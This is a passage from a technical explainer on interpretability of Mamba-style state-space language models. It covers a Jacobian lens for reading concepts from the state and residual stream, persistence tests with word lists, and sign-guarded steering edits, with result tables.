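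and the program computes $g_t$ from the last position backwards. It treats the coefficients $\bar A$ of this layer as constants. Unlike in the attribution methods with frozen gates, this is not an approximation, because the coefficients depend on the layer's inputs and not on its state. The derivatives through later layers include the effect on their coefficients.

Unlike an input-space projection, this calculation carries the state forward to the outputs instead of back to the inputs. It can still help identify earlier inputs because a language model uses the same vocabulary for inputs and outputs. However, the list doesn't show where a word occurred, and the word may not have occurred at all. In one of Wang and Reid's examples, a question mentions the Space Needle and asks what lies north of the US state it is in. The lens finds "Seattle", which is not in the question.

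#### What the average keeps

As with the averaged state gradients of the LSTM language models, effects with opposite signs can cancel. Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, show exactly how this affects the lens. For a direction $v$ of length 1, they write

$$\lVert J v\rVert = a(v)\,\rho_\tau(v)\,\rho_c(v).$$

Here $a(v)$ is the average size of the effect in single contexts and at single distances. The other two factors, each between 0 and 1, measure how similar the effect is across distances and across contexts. The lens therefore favours directions whose effect persists over many tokens and is similar in different texts. For example, in the earlier network where 10% of words are negations, averaging over the next ten steps shrinks the effect from 1 to 0.36.

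Ostrow and colleagues also prove that a direction selected by the lens may account for very little or very much of the variation in the model's activity. So a short list of words can leave out most of what the vector contains.

Wang and Reid compared Jacobians of Mamba-2's residual stream for 200 different texts. The average cosine similarity between two of these Jacobians was 0.033 at the first layer, 0.161 in the middle and 0.537 near the end. In early layers, an average Jacobian can therefore be quite unlike the Jacobian for any particular text.

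*Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) justifies the lens differently, by relating it to the linear readout that predicts the outputs with the least squared error. It also describes how nonlinearity and non-Gaussian states make the lens differ from that readout. Ostrow and colleagues doubt this type of argument because the hidden states of transformers are far from Gaussian. The lens is also limited to single-token concepts, and Gurnee and colleagues found its output mostly uninterpretable in roughly the first third of a transformer's layers.

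### State and residual stream in Mamba-2

Wang and Reid tested the lens on six kinds of prompt for which they knew an intermediate concept, such as the result of the first step in a calculation or the correct spelling of a mistyped word. They recorded the concept's best rank across 63 layers. A concept that ranks first scores 1, one that ranks tenth scores 0.5, and one that ranks hundredth or lower scores 0. The table gives the average scores for Mamba-2 with 2.7 billion parameters. As a control, they scrambled the coordinates of the state before applying the lens.

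| Task | Residual stream | State | Scrambled state | Residual stream and state | Residual stream and scrambled state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions with two steps | 0.475 | 0.557 | 0.021 | 0.679 | 0.431 |
| Several languages | 0.362 | 0.615 | 0.056 | 0.647 | 0.312 |
| Order of operations | 0.460 | 0.795 | 0.164 | 0.807 | 0.515 |
| Poetry | 0.029 | 0.101 | 0.049 | 0.114 | 0.092 |
| Association | 0.058 | 0.237 | 0.022 | 0.231 | 0.117 |
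| Typo correction | 0.303 | 0.706 | 0.040 | 0.714 | 0.350 |

The state scores higher than the residual stream on every task, and far higher than the scrambled state on every task except poetry. On poetry, the state scores about twice as high as the scrambled state, but both scores are low. When combined with the residual stream, the scrambled state scores 0.092, close to the real state's 0.114.

The last column also shows a problem with the combined readout. On four of the six tasks, adding a scrambled state to the residual stream gives a higher score than the residual stream alone. A scrambled state has no meaningful content for the lens, so some of the gain must come from how the method combines and scores the two vectors. Taking the best of 63 layers may contribute, because it gives a word many chances to rank high by luck. The scores for the state alone are more reliable evidence than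 the combined scores.

Other Mamba models gave similar results. The state scored higher than the residual stream on five tasks in Mamba-1, five in one version of Mamba-3 and four in another. These counts are slightly biased towards the state because Wang and Reid used the best version of the state lens for each task.

### Readable, persistent and used

These scores show that a concept is readable, meaning that the lens ranks it high at some position and layer. A separate test is needed to show that the concept is persistent, meaning that it stays readable as the model processes more tokens. Another is needed to show that it is used, meaning that changing it in the state changes the answer accordingly.

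In the Space Needle question, "Seattle" ranked first in the state of one of Mamba-2's middle layers from the end of the word "Needle" to the end of the question. In the residual stream, it dropped out of the top 100 in every layer while the model processed the words about the northern border, then returned to first place at the last token. But in a question about the month whose birthstone is the emerald, "May" never reached the top 100 in the state. It appeared only in the residual stream, late in the question, and the model still correctly answered that the month is number 5. So a concept's absence from the state's list doesn't mean that the model lacks it.

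#### Lists of 80 words

To measure persistence more systematically, Wang and Reid gave the models lists of 80 words: 20 countries, 20 first names, 20 surnames and 20 cities. After each word, they counted how many of the words so far were among the lens's top five in at least one layer. Over the last quarter of the list, the count for the state averaged 7.5 in Mamba-1, 6.7 in Mamba-2 and 5.9 in Mamba-3, compared with 2.1 for the residual stream of Pythia-2.8B, a transformer.

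They take this as evidence that the state is an additional store of earlier content. However, the result is hard to relate to memory for distant words because the saved data contain only the counts, not the words. The six or seven readable words could be the most recent ones. In the one list with published intermediate counts, the lens found 6, 6, 5 and 9 words in Mamba-3 after 20, 40, 60 and 80 words. These counts fit either a moving window over recent words or a limited store of words from the whole list.

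The count also depends heavily on how many layers the researchers examine. For Mamba-2, it fell to 3.1 when they used 23 layers instead of 63. Mamba-3 has only 23 layers with a fitted state lens, so its lower count doesn't show that it retains less than Mamba-2. Counting by a different method, which expresses the lens's output as a combination of word directions, gives 18.7 words for Mamba-1 and 18.6 for Mamba-2.

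Some hits may reflect the category rather than the individual word. If the state encoded only that the list includes countries, the lens would probably rank common country names high, and many of those are on the list. Counting how many equally common names that are not on the list also rank high would measure this effect.

### Steering a model through its state

Let $a$ and $b$ be the directions of two words in the state, each scaled to length 1. Wang and Reid tried to replace the first word with the second in two main ways. The first, coordinate exchange, follows a method from Gurnee and colleagues and swaps the state's coordinates along $a$ and $b$. The second is their own and always moves the state from $a$ towards $b$:

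$$h' = h + |a^{\top} h|\,(b - a).$$

The absolute value matters when the coordinate along $a$ is negative. Suppose the two directions are perpendicular and the state's coordinates along them are −1 and 2. Exchanging the coordinates gives 2 and −1, which lowers the coordinate of the word the edit was supposed to promote. The second method, which Wang and Reid call sign-guarded steering, gives −2 and 3, so it raises that coordinate instead.

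In the simpler test, the prompt asks for a member of a category, such as a country. If the unedited model would answer "Canada", the researchers might try to change the answer to "Brazil". They counted an edit as successful if it moved the new word from below tenth place into the top five. In the harder test, the edited word is an intermediate step. If a question asks for Einstein's first name and the edit replaces Einstein with Newton, the edit succeeds only if the model answers "Isaac".

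The table shows edits to the state alone. Nemotron-3.5, made by NVIDIA, combines Mamba-2 layers with attention.

| Model | Names the new word, exchange | Names the new word, guarded steering | Gives the requested answer, guarded steering | Outputs the new word instead of the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba-1 | 31 of 446 | 290 of 446 | 1 of 90 | 0 of 90 |
| Mamba-2 | 1 of 335 | 258 of 335 | 2 of 90 | 10 of 90 |
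| Mamba-3 | 7 of 728 | 662 of 728 | 16 of 90 | 14 of 90 |
| Nemotron-3.5 | 0 of 621 | 489 of 621 | 5 of 90 | 31 of 90 |

Guarded steering clearly made the models output the new word. Random edits of the same size almost never did, and reversed edits in Mamba-2 never did, so the direction of the edit matters. Its size also matters. When Wang and Reid limited the edits in Mamba-2 to a small fixed size, only 49 of 335 succeeded, although the new word's rank improved in 332 cases. Comparing guarded steering with exchange is less informative, because the two methods change the state by different amounts.

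The models rarely used the new word in further reasoning. Even without the edit, Mamba-1, Mamba-2 and Mamba-3 each gave the requested answer in one case, and Nemotron gave it in none. Only Mamba-3 gave it substantially more often after the edit.

Editing the residual stream as well made all four models name the new word more often, up to 621 of 621 times in Nemotron. But on the two-step questions, Mamba-3's successes fell from 16 to 0, and it output the new word itself in 74 of 90 cases. In the Einstein example, all four models answered "Newton". A strong edit may make the new word so likely as an output that it displaces the answer. Wang and Reid list this among several hypotheses that their data cannot distinguish.

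The models may still use their states for reasoning despite these failures. The unedited models answered only 20 to 49 of the 90 original questions correctly, so they may not have known the answers to the altered questions either. For Mamba-1, the edits on these questions also covered only 12 of the 33 middle layers. The result also depends on the kind of edit. With a version of the lens that ignores the path through future states, and without the absolute value, edits to Mamba-3's state redirected 19 of 90 answers, compared with 1 of 90 for random directions.

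Another experiment tested whether Mamba-2 needs the readable content of its state. At each token, in all 33 middle layers, the researchers removed up to ten word directions that best described the state. All 37 previously correct answers stayed correct. The most readable part of the state was therefore not necessary for these answers, although the same information may have survived in other directions or in the residual stream. Similarly, Kakati and Puhan found that the contributions assigned to an image model's memory did not predict the effect of removing it.
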